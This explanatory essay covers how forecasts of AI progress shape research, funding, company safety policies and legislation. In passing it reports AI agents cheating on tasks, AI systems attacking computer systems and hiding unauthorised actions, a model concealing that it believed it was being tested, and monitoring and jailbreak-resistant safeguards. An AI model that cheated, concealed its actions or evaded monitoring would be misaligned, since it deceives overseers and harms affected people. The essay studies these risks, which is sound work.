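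The number of tasks a reviewer needs to check depends on the agent's propensity to cheat. If an agent cheats in 0.8 per cent of tasks, a reviewer who inspects 50 of them, and recognises cheating every time, has a one in three chance of finding a case. If it cheats in 62.8 per cent, inspecting two or three tasks would probably be enough to find one. The 50 inspections take one reviewer five weeks today. A year from now they would take 16 weeks on the slower trend and 50 weeks on the faster one. A company that relies on spot checks and expects the faster trend should therefore start now to develop another way to catch rare cheating.

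## Choosing research and careers by AI timelines

METR's trend line gave its staff a reason to start on harder tests early, because they knew roughly how long such tests take to build. Researchers, students and funders try to use timelines in the same way to choose projects, degrees and grants. A student who expects AI to match top experts by 2030 may see little point in a doctorate that ends in 2032. Several people in AI safety argue that the date seldom changes what anyone should do. Others think timelines should affect these decisions, provided people plan for the whole range of possible dates.

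### The case for ignoring the date

In 2022 John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, argued that timelines mostly don't matter to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He estimated that researchers could implement their best current idea, run basic tests and deploy it within about 18 months. He thought the true figure was probably under six months, but allowed extra because people underestimate how long projects take. If advanced AI is further off than that, he argued, researchers have time to find a better idea, so they should work on understanding the problem, whether the AI is 10, 30 or 100 years away.

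An organisation might have to choose between recruiting a brilliant student who needs three to five years of study and an experienced researcher who can contribute now but won't improve much. The date when advanced AI arrives affects that choice only if it falls within about five years. Wentworth accepted that the difference between 10 and 30 years might matter a great deal to humanity's chances of survival, but he didn't think it affected most decisions.

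Brundage reached a similar conclusion about policy, partly from his experience at OpenAI. He granted that people should act differently if artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most of what people can) is one year away rather than 100. But he thought governments and companies should do much the same things across a more plausible range of dates: assess risks more rigorously, coordinate with one another, hire competent people and begin serious regulation. Most of these steps also help with AI systems already in use. He said he would reconsider if someone showed him realistic cases in which different dates led to very different policies.

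Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, went further in 2025, arguing that a plan that changes with every new forecast is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She had seen people give up promising projects that might not peak until 2029, spend months looking for something faster, and end up with something worse. She proposes an indefinite pause in developing the most advanced models, which she thinks makes sense however fast AI is improving.

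A pause depends on dates more than this suggests, because its supporters have to win before companies build the models they are worried about. One commenter on timelines thought a pause was the best response if advanced AI comes soon, but was less sure about a pause if it comes late, because some research programmes might then have time to succeed. Insisting on a plan that works at every date can also rule out a better bet. For the funder choosing between two safety programmes, the long research effort was the better bet even though it would succeed only if AI came late.

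AI timelines also look closer to Wentworth's limits than they did in 2022. According to *Timelines to what?* (2026), a post from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, Ryan Greenblatt gives a 25 per cent chance that AI will fully automate AI research and development by September 2028, and a 50 per cent chance by March 2031. Someone who accepts those figures and Wentworth's five-year limit has to take the date into account when recruiting.

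### Large grants and unfamiliar AI

Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written widely on AI risk, gave Brundage a counterexample. Some projects, such as funding a frontier AI company, could use up nearly all the money available to effective altruism, a movement of donors and researchers who try to do the most good they can. If a project helps only when AGI arrives within ten years, doubling the probability of that justifies paying twice as much for the same result.

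Suppose a programme costs $1.5 billion and does $10 billion of good, but only if AGI comes within ten years. If the chance of that is 10 per cent, the programme's expected benefit is $1 billion and the funder should refuse, but at 20 per cent it is $2 billion and the funder should pay. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* values such a revision by comparing the best plan under the old beliefs with the best plan under the new ones, using the new beliefs to judge both. Here the old plan yields nothing and the new one yields an expected $500 million after costs, so the revision is worth $500 million.

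Brundage replied that if he rewrote his argument, he would probably mention this as a prominent exception. He still suspected that the value of funding a preferred company depended less on AI timelines than it seemed to, since the company could also influence norms and policy if timelines were longer.

Wentworth's critics argued that when AI arrives is evidence about what kind of AI it will be. AI that arrives within a few years will probably resemble today's models, most of which use a design called the transformer, but AI that arrives in 2045 may use a design nobody has invented yet. One commenter gave the example of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, where findings about transformers might not help with another design.

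Wentworth agreed that the design matters a great deal, but thought forecasters should predict it directly. In his view, the date largely depends on which design succeeds first, not the other way around. A commenter answered that some evidence about dates has nothing to do with designs. If the world lost the ability to make computer chips, for example, AGI would come much later, and researchers would have more time to find an alternative to the transformer.

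An invented example shows how knowing when AI will arrive could help a funder by giving a clue to its design. Suppose AI is equally likely to come early or late, and has a 90 per cent chance of using today's design if it comes early and 30 per cent if late. Research tied to today's design yields 100 units of benefit if that design lasts and nothing otherwise, while general research yields 50 either way. A funder who knows only these odds should choose the specific research, which yields 60 on average. Learning the date would raise the average to 70, because the funder would switch to general research if AI were coming late. Learning the design would raise it to 80, and also knowing the date would add nothing. In this example, Wentworth is right that forecasting the design is more useful, but a funder who can't get that forecast still gains from knowing the date.

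### Planning over the whole range

One of Elmore's critics, who thought better timelines would be very useful, agreed with her that people plan too much around a single year. The philosopher Toby Ord makes this his main argument in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026). He argues that well-informed people disagree so much about when AI will transform the world that everyone should spread their probability over a wide range rather than hold either short or long timelines.

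Many forecasters already give a wide range of dates. Kokotajlo is known for short timelines, and he thinks the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks is 2028. But he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 per cent range is from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's median for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned is 2038, with an 80 per cent range of three to 100 years.

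Kokotajlo's distribution puts a 28 per cent chance on the current American presidential term, 35 per cent on the next, 13 per cent on the one after and 24 per cent on everything later. An official who planned only for the most likely term would have a 65 per cent chance of being wrong.

Ord warns against two ways of misusing this uncertainty. A minister might take it as permission to believe the most convenient date, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Or the minister might wait for the experts to agree, which they probably won't do until the events have begun.

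The date transformative AI arrives can also change whether a policy helps at all, which is the sort of case Brundage asked for. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China. If transformative AI comes soon, the restrictions may keep China behind when it arrives. If it comes in 2035, Ord thinks they may well have backfired, because China will have had 13 years and a strong incentive to build its own chip industry. He reports that the White House considered this when drafting the rules but was focused on shorter timelines.

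Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, and that the chance of transformative AI arriving in that time is about 1 in 5. If the book is worthless when AI comes first, its expected value is 80 per cent of what it would otherwise have been. The book therefore remains the best choice unless the writer has a quicker project worth more than that.

If the chance of AI within five years were 1 in 2, the threshold would be 50 per cent. The difference between those two forecasts therefore affects the choice only for writers whose quicker project is worth between 50 and 80 per cent as much as the book. Ord thinks people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it would still be best about half the time after allowing for timelines.

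Ord concludes that governments do too little to prepare for an early arrival, while people who already work on AI safety may take on too few projects that need five years or more. When he met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Ord also helped found Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give part of their income to charity and now has more than 10,000 members. Both are successes, so a fair estimate of what slow projects achieve would also have to include the fields and organisations that never grew.

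### Early or late leverage

People planning over a range of dates need to know the probability that AI arrives on each date and estimate how much good they could do if it came then. This potential for good is called leverage, and it may differ greatly between early and late arrival.

Greenblatt agrees that timelines should be broad, but thinks most people should focus on the short ones because their work has more leverage there. Few people are working on the problem now, and many more will join if AI takes longer. If AI comes soon, we also have a good idea which companies will build it, by what methods and under which governments, so we can aim our efforts better. He thinks an early arrival is more dangerous, so most safety work can achieve more in that case. He also expects work aimed at an early arrival to remain fairly useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at a late arrival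 would be if AI comes early.

Will MacAskill, who founded Giving What We Can with Ord, and Mia Taylor question this in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026). They compare worlds in which AI fully automates AI research and development by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, and distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future:

benefit of preventing a takeover = reduction in the chance of a takeover × value of a future without one

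benefit of improving the future = increase in that value × chance of avoiding a takeover

Greenblatt's arguments mostly concern how far people can reduce the chance of a takeover, in which AI seizes control from humans. MacAskill and Taylor add that the future being protected may be worth more at some dates than at others. They estimate that it is worth 30 to 50 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because an early, rapid transition is more likely to leave a few people holding most of the power. They also estimate that it is worth 55 to 90 per cent more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2045 one, mainly because they expect authoritarian governments to have more influence by 2045.

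A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced people who can start at once would achieve this larger reduction. Funders probably would not, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well in a year or two.

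| Kind of effort | When its leverage is probably highest |
|---|---|
| Direct work against a takeover | AI arrives nearer 2 years from now than 10 |
| Funding work against a takeover | AI arrives nearer 10 years from now than 2 |
| Improving a future without a takeover | AI arrives more than 10 years from now |

More time also lets a movement grow. By one estimate, effective altruism has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, a rate that would multiply its resources by between two and six over the eight years from 2027 to 2035. But other people's resources would grow too, leaving less for the movement to add.

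MacAskill and Taylor call their work a rough research note. The comparison depends on political judgements that no forecast of AI capabilities can supply, such as how much worse the future would be if China led in AI. The comparison also leaves out how likely each scenario is. If the 2035 scenario were twice as likely as the 2027 one, the researcher would need to achieve a reduction of 2.6 to 3 points in the 2027 scenario to justify concentrating on it.

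People may plan for an early or a late arrival depending on how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving early, with a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, and an 80 per cent chance of arriving late, with a 5 per cent risk. An early arrival then accounts for 6 percentage points of the 10 per cent total risk, even though it is less likely, which is a reason to plan for it. But people who think an early arrival would almost certainly be fatal may think they have a better chance of making a difference if AI arrives late.

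Funders are also debating how much to give now and how much to save for later. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, MacAskill suggested in a draft that a large donor might give away 5 per cent of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029 and invest the rest until AI starts to improve extremely fast. Manifund, a charitable funding platform, recommends giving 30 to 50 per cent. It accepts that investments in AI could do very well over the next few years. Its first objection is that charitable funding will grow even faster than those investments, so money given later would count for less. This disagreement is about what other donors will do, so a more precise date for advanced AI would not settle it.

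### Whether to take a master's degree

*Timelines to what?* works through a career decision to show which estimate matters most. A student is considering a master's degree in public policy from January 2027 to December 2028. From then until the end of 2036, the student would do 40 per cent more good per year than without the degree.

Suppose the student plans around a median date of late 2033 for transformative AI. Starting work immediately gives seven years of work at the ordinary rate. Taking the degree first gives five years at 1.4 times that rate, which amounts to the same total.

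The post proposes asking when people will make the most important decisions about AI, instead of when AI will reach some level of capability. Greenblatt endorsed a rough split that puts 15 per cent of the importance before 2029, 25 per cent in 2029–2032, 20 per cent in 2033–2036 and 40 per cent later. This split differs from his capability forecast, which gives a 25 per cent chance of fully automated AI research by September 2028. Some of the most important decisions will come after AI research is fully automated, including how to use the AI's capabilities.

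On this split, taking the degree is slightly better than not taking it. A student who takes it loses 15 points by missing the period before 2029, but gains 18 by doing 40 per cent more good during periods worth 45 points. The degree has no effect after 2036, so those years don't change the comparison.

The post then adjusts for leverage by multiplying the importance of the years before 2029 by 3 and that of the years after 2036 by 1/3, leaving the middle periods unchanged. The results are 45, 25, 20 and 13.3, which add up to 103.3, so the post rescales them to total 100 per cent.

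| Period | Equal weights | Weights of 3, 1, 1 and 1/3 | Weights of 1/3, 1, 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 3% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 15% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 12% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 71% |
| Net effect of the degree, in points | +3 | −26 | +8 |

All three columns use the same forecast. With the post's weights, the degree becomes a clear mistake, because it would have to double the student's effectiveness, instead of raising it by 40 per cent, to break even. The last column reverses the weights, as someone might if they think a late arrival offers the most leverage, and the degree then looks better than it did with equal weights.

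The choice changes once the weight on the years before 2029 exceeds 1.2. The post takes its figure of 3 from a 2024 survey at Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question, and it says the weights are quite possibly "totally wrong". It adds that the arguments for higher ratios seem about as good as those for lower ones.

The weights also determine how useful a better forecast would be. With equal weights, raising the share before 2029 from 15 to 18 per cent, and shrinking the other periods in proportion, would make the degree a mistake. With a weight of 3, the degree would be worth taking only if the share fell below 7 per cent. A student who thinks leverage is about the same in every period should therefore follow the forecasts closely, while one who is confident that early work counts three times as much can start work without following most of them.

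### Anthropic's interpretability team

Anthropic's interpretability team had long tried to understand neural networks completely, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published in December 2026, Lindsey (2026) writes that over the previous year the team had moved towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It also took up new ways of describing how models think, at different levels of detail.

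Lindsey's first reasons concern problems Anthropic already has. Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up unauthorised actions. Investigators need to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and interpretability can help them find out. The team also wants to catch misbehaviour during training or use.

Another reason does involve a prediction. Companies monitor a model partly by reading the reasoning it writes before answering, and Lindsey expects this to become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The prediction doesn't include a year for AGI, but it specifies which ability will improve and which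 safeguard will suffer, so researchers can respond by learning to inspect models' internal activity directly.

Research results mattered too. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is going well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such method, which Anthropic published in May. It uses two copies of the model under study. One turns a snapshot of the model's internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. The researchers reward the pair for accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about that activity.

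The descriptions make sense to people even though the training doesn't require it, and they grew more informative during training in all three models tested. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools of this kind on its products, although Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

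Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a move from reverse-engineering whole models towards solving particular safety problems, with tests to measure progress. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the team, said that case studies had influenced his thinking about the team's direction. The first he mentioned was Anthropic's use of interpretability to study whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 detected that it was being tested.

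Timelines may still have influenced Anthropic's choice of an 18-month window, which happens to match Wentworth's limit for alignment research. His rule is that a team should apply its best existing ideas if it expects AGI within that time, and otherwise mostly keep building its understanding. Anthropic's team has moved towards applying existing ideas, although it continues some basic science. But the incidents and the trouble with written reasoning would be good reasons for that move even if AGI were decades away.

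New evidence also supports the older programme. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Cammarata argues that researchers gave up too early on studying networks directly. Many had concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas into the same neurons, partly because almost none of the last-layer neurons in one well-known image model made sense. Cammarata attributes this to ordinary faults in the model's design and to weak tools. When the design is improved but the size and training data stay the same, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. He calls this a working hypothesis, and understanding single neurons is still a long way from explaining why a model tried to cover up what it had done.

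If Anthropic's team learned for certain that AGI was 20 years away, it would still have incidents to investigate and models to monitor. It might move some people back to attempting complete understanding, but only if it thought the attempt could succeed. Cammarata's work on neurons is better evidence than any timeline of whether it could.

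## Company and legal thresholds that replace a date with a trigger

A company can decide in advance what it will do when an AI model gains a dangerous ability, without predicting when that will happen. Such a rule needs a trigger, an observable result that sets off the planned action. Karnofsky (2024), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, calls these rules if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, the company must have risk mitigations Y in place, delaying deployment if necessary.

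Part of the appeal is political. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) argues that people need to agree only on what a company should do if certain situations arise, not on whether major risks are imminent. Someone who thinks a model will never help a novice build a weapon loses little by promising to act if one does. By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, and sixteen companies had said they would have something similar by early 2025.

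Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from 2023. The company has since acted on one of the policy's triggers and publicly explained why it was giving up much of the approach.

### Claude Opus 4 and the weapons threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. A model would reach one threshold if it could significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain, produce or deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It would then need stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says a model would also need these safeguards if the company had not yet established that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold.

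The decision began with the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), that model was far enough below the threshold that ordinary protections were sufficient, but it had improved on some tests related to biological weapons. Anthropic expected later models to soon approach or cross the threshold. It therefore decided to put the stricter protections on its next top model whether or not that model turned out to need them, which also let its engineers start looking for faults in them early.

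That model was Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. It clearly outperformed Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any model they had tried. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold, but activated the protections anyway. "We're not claiming affirmatively we know for sure this model is risky," Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, says in TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*.

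Anthropic designed its safeguards around a threat model. After consulting biosecurity experts, it concluded that AI would add most to the danger by helping with long, failure-prone processes over many exchanges. It therefore concentrated on universal jailbreaks, ways of prompting that reliably get past a model's defences and could let someone get help throughout a project, rather than trying to block every fact, such as the chemical formula of the nerve agent sarin. Separate AI models, called classifiers, check what users write and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of material about biological weapons. Anthropic also limited how fast data can leave its secure systems. The file holding a model's parameters is so large that stealing it would require moving an unusual amount of data, which security staff could notice.

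There was some evidence that the classifiers worked. Experts needed considerable effort to find universal jailbreaks, and the few potentially effective ones that testers found could be fixed. But nobody measured how much the classifiers reduced the chance of an attack. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work mainly on the policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that the company would not have become so resistant to jailbreaks without something like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth the effort.

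The security standard changed shortly before the company had to meet it. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy changelog that on 14 May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Karnofsky thinks the company could not realistically have protected against skilled employees with authorised access in the time it had. Even if he is right, the change means that a company short of time can meet the requirement its own trigger imposes by redefining the safeguard.

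### Why Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause

Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The company counts the Opus 4 safeguards as a success but says capability thresholds proved far more ambiguous than it had expected (Anthropic, 2026). In biology, for example, quick tests could no longer rule out a serious risk but couldn't establish one either. A laboratory trial the company supported left the question open, partly because stronger models were available by the time the trial ended.

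Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single risk threshold that companies would reach early enough to avoid doing serious harm, but with evidence strong enough to persuade governments to act. More than nine months after Anthropic activated the safeguards, it had no compelling evidence that the risk they addressed was high.

The next thresholds were a bigger problem because the old policy implied that models above them would need protection from state-backed hackers. RAND had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible", and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach those abilities within two years. If Anthropic had declared that a model had crossed one of these thresholds, it would have had to pause or slow down on its own. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant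 abilities, though he doesn't think the company made unreasonable calls. An ambiguous test is most open to a convenient reading when the required action would hurt the company.

The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company dropped its commitment to pause but did not weaken any existing safeguard. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, an assessment of its overall risk. Karnofsky concedes that a policy flexible enough to let a company do the right thing also lets it do nothing. He hopes outsiders will pressure companies by comparing what they publish.

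The roadmap reintroduced target dates. One of its first goals was for Anthropic's own staff and tools to find jailbreaks at least as well as all its outside bounty hunters combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives the target date as 1 January 2027, with "moderate confidence" of success, and reports that the company finished in October 2026. Judging whether a target date is early enough requires a capability forecast, because the answer depends on when a model will need the safeguard.

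### A trigger set off by a forecast

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets another threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A model meets it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also meets it if AI capabilities start improving at twice the previous rate and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. At that rate, one year brings two years of ordinary progress. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, the combined gain is ninefold in an ordinary year and 81-fold in a year at double the rate.

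Anthropic can count this doubling as soon as it observes or expects it. On 10 November 2026, it told the American securities regulator that it had met the threshold. According to the filing, which Zinner (2026) quotes in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress rather than on current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had said publicly that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

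The forecast let Anthropic act before the evidence was conclusive, but the company also had less to do than under its old policy. Karnofsky writes that crossing the equivalent line in that policy would have required a pause or slowdown. Under version 3.4, the company's own plans at this threshold include research into much stronger security, complete logs of its AI development and an outside review of its risk assessment. He had expected honesty about risk to become easier once an unwelcome conclusion had less severe consequences. The November decision fits that expectation, though one case can't establish it.

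### How early to set a trigger

If a safeguard takes months to build, a trigger set at the dangerous level of ability goes off too late. The company has to set it lower, by as much as AI will improve in the meantime. For an ability that doubles every d months and a safeguard that takes L months to build,

trigger level = dangerous level ÷ 2^(L/d)

Suppose a model becomes dangerous once it can do tasks that take a person 160 hours, and the safeguard takes six months to prepare. If the length of tasks models can do doubles every seven months, the company should start work when models reach about 88 hours. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the latest rate on METR's measure, the company should start at about 50 hours. A company that planned to start at 88 hours would have about three months instead of six if the faster rate held. If it also tested its models only every three months, it might not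 discover that they had passed 88 hours until just before they reached 160.

Anthropic's first policy included a margin to allow for a sixfold increase in scale between tests. In October 2024 the company admitted that in one area it had not designed its tests to establish the margin. It could not confidently make the predictions this required, so it had relied on observation and rough estimates. It thought the danger was minimal at the time but warned that it might need quantitative predictions later.

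The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must define tiers of risk and describe the safeguards each tier would require. They must also estimate when they reasonably foresee having a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their existing models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and companies must justify it and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind it.

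This duty links the estimated date to the action it is meant to inform, which most published timelines don't do. A regulator could compare that date with the time needed to build the safeguard. But the companies define their own tiers, so the forecasts are useful only to the extent that those tiers track danger.

### RAND's advice to governments

Governments usually need longer than companies to prepare. In an April 2026 RAND study, Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when advanced AI arrives. Large language models did most of the study's drafting, while the researchers directed, checked and revised the text.

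| Policy | When the study would have governments act |
|---|---|
| Technical staff, testing of AI systems, tracking of trends | Now, whatever the timeline |
| Safety and security rules | When a model demonstrates a dangerous ability, before its release |
| Support for research and infrastructure | Continuously |
| Help for displaced workers | When effects on jobs and wages appear, using systems built beforehand |

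Other choices make sense only on particular timelines. Officials who impose strict safety requirements in the near term are assuming that advanced AI is coming soon, while those who wait to see what happens to jobs are assuming it is not. The researchers want officials to state these assumptions and revisit them as evidence comes in. For security, they recommend planning on the shorter of the plausible timelines, because they think being unprepared would do much more harm than building a testing programme too early. They also warn against taking this reasoning too far, since it could justify almost any precaution. Premature rules can burden small companies and discourage research, and nobody can measure how many inventions are lost as a result.

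They recommend concrete triggers, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks by itself or automating more than half of AI research, but they warn against "trip wires" that would set off a policy automatically. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, and policy changed little in response to any of them. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about what they mean once AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw.

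These triggers would start a review, and officials would then decide what to do. That avoids Anthropic's problem of being bound to an action that no longer seemed sensible. It also gives up much of what made if-then commitments attractive, because officials could hold the review and do nothing. The first trigger is close to being met, since models can already do about a week's work on METR's tests. The second is hard to observe from outside because AI companies hold most of the relevant data and may be reluctant to share it.

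The researchers think decision-makers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts don't show how a decision would affect the outcome. They suggest asking how a timeline would change under different investments or diplomatic agreements. But better questions may not be enough, because the researchers also say that officials seldom build forecasts into their plans unless somebody senior directs them to.

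### Waiting periods for new models

In late 2026, several people proposed slowing AI development without stopping it. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. His November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of frontier AI development as a whole. He still considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

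The speed limit would make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to the pressure on AI companies to keep up with rivals and satisfy investors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time.

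This rule doesn't require anyone to forecast a date, because the wait starts when a company finishes training a model that advances the frontier. But someone has to recognise such a model. Kaplan's evidence suggests that training compute, the number of operations used in training, would be a bad measure for this, even though a company can count it before running any tests. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan writes that the company trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. A rule that applied only above that number would have missed those frontier models. Regulators would have to test capabilities directly, and they would face the same ambiguity that Anthropic faced with Opus 4.

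It is also unclear how much time the wait would gain. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the rule in the AI Futures Project's model of how fast AI might improve itself. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, because researchers carried on with the best model already in use, which was only slightly worse. Both delays are shorter than the "extra year or two" whose safety benefits Amodei had written about. These figures come from one model of a process nobody has observed, but they do estimate what the rule would achieve.

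Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses the 14 days as hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI starts improving itself, so the waits would total only 12 weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China, so he would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. He and Amodei disagree mostly about how long the safety work will take and what China would do, so they could agree on every capability forecast and still recommend different policies.

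Some of the confusion comes from the word "pacing". Leicht complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knows what it means in practice, and fears that policymakers in a hurry will adopt a flawed version. The Institute for Progress (IFP) finds good evidence that AI research is moving towards full automation, but says people understand much less about how much this would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. It still favours some preparation, partly because a public backlash could otherwise produce worse policies, such as broad bans on new data centres.

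Anthropic has also put off the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety and security by then. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company has paused the general release of new advanced models too. The date depends on progress on the safeguards, so the company doesn't have to predict when a dangerous ability will arrive. Amodei says the delay allowed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. But Anthropic decides for itself when it is satisfied, and a count of issues doesn't show how many of them mattered.

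### Bills, critics and resilience

A law would take the decision away from the company, but it takes time to come into force. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress with one Republican backer, would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If models can now do 40-hour tasks and that length doubles every 3.6 months, they will be able to do 1,280-hour tasks, or about eight months of work, by the time the limits apply. If it doubles every seven months, they will be able to do tasks of about 240 hours. Legislators who want to write a specific threshold into such a law therefore need a forecast, and these two trends would lead them to set very different thresholds.

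David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that a leading company wants rules that would protect it from competitors. Compulsory risk assessments and audits could have that effect, since a large company can absorb the cost more easily than a small one. The waiting period is a weaker example because it would apply to companies whose models advance the frontier, and rivals behind them could use the time to catch up. Whatever Anthropic's motives, a legislature could test the charge by asking what each requirement would cost a smaller developer.

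In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan doubt that the speed of AI progress deserves so much attention. They argue that AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what the models can do. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Offline backups, for example, help protect a hospital against a cyberattack whether the attacker's model arrives next month or in three years, and the hospital can keep them without waiting for anyone to declare that a threshold has been crossed.

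Resilience would have helped with the uncertainty over Opus 4, because a government can screen orders for synthetic DNA without knowing whether a particular model is dangerous. It also protects against models that people can download, which a company's own triggers cannot control. But there is still little evidence for such measures, and many take years to put in place. A four-month delay might give a hospital enough time to install its backlog of patches, but it would be of little use to one that needs three years to replace its computers.

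## Writing forecasting questions that would change a view

A hospital can justify keeping offline backups under almost any AI forecast, but when a choice depends on what AI will do, someone has to decide which events to forecast. Forecasting tournaments need questions they can resolve within a year or two, such as whether an AI model will score above 70 per cent on a coding test. A government may care more about whether AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070, but nobody can resolve that question in time to act on the answer.

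Karger and colleagues call this a trade-off between rigour and relevance. They would ask both kinds of question and use reciprocal scoring for the distant ones. The organisers divide forecasters with good records into two teams, and each team predicts the other's median answer. The organisers can score the teams within days, even if the event is decades away. In earlier experiments, people who predicted one another's forecasts were often as accurate about real events as people who predicted the events directly. But if both teams share a mistaken view of 2070, reciprocal scoring will reward them for it.

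They also want tournaments to reward good explanations. A writer gains points if an explanation moves readers' forecasts closer to the truth, and loses points if it persuades them but misleads them. Suppose an explanation moves a reader's forecast from 40 to 70 per cent. If the event happens, the reader's squared error falls from 0.36 to 0.09, and the writer gains 0.27. If it doesn't happen, the error rises from 0.16 to 0.49, and the writer loses 0.33.

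Forecasters would estimate how much each policy would reduce the probability of a disaster if a government adopted it immediately, then divide that reduction by the policy's cost. Karger and colleagues insist on using the absolute reduction because halving a 1 in 1,000 risk prevents far more harm than halving a 1 in 100,000 risk.

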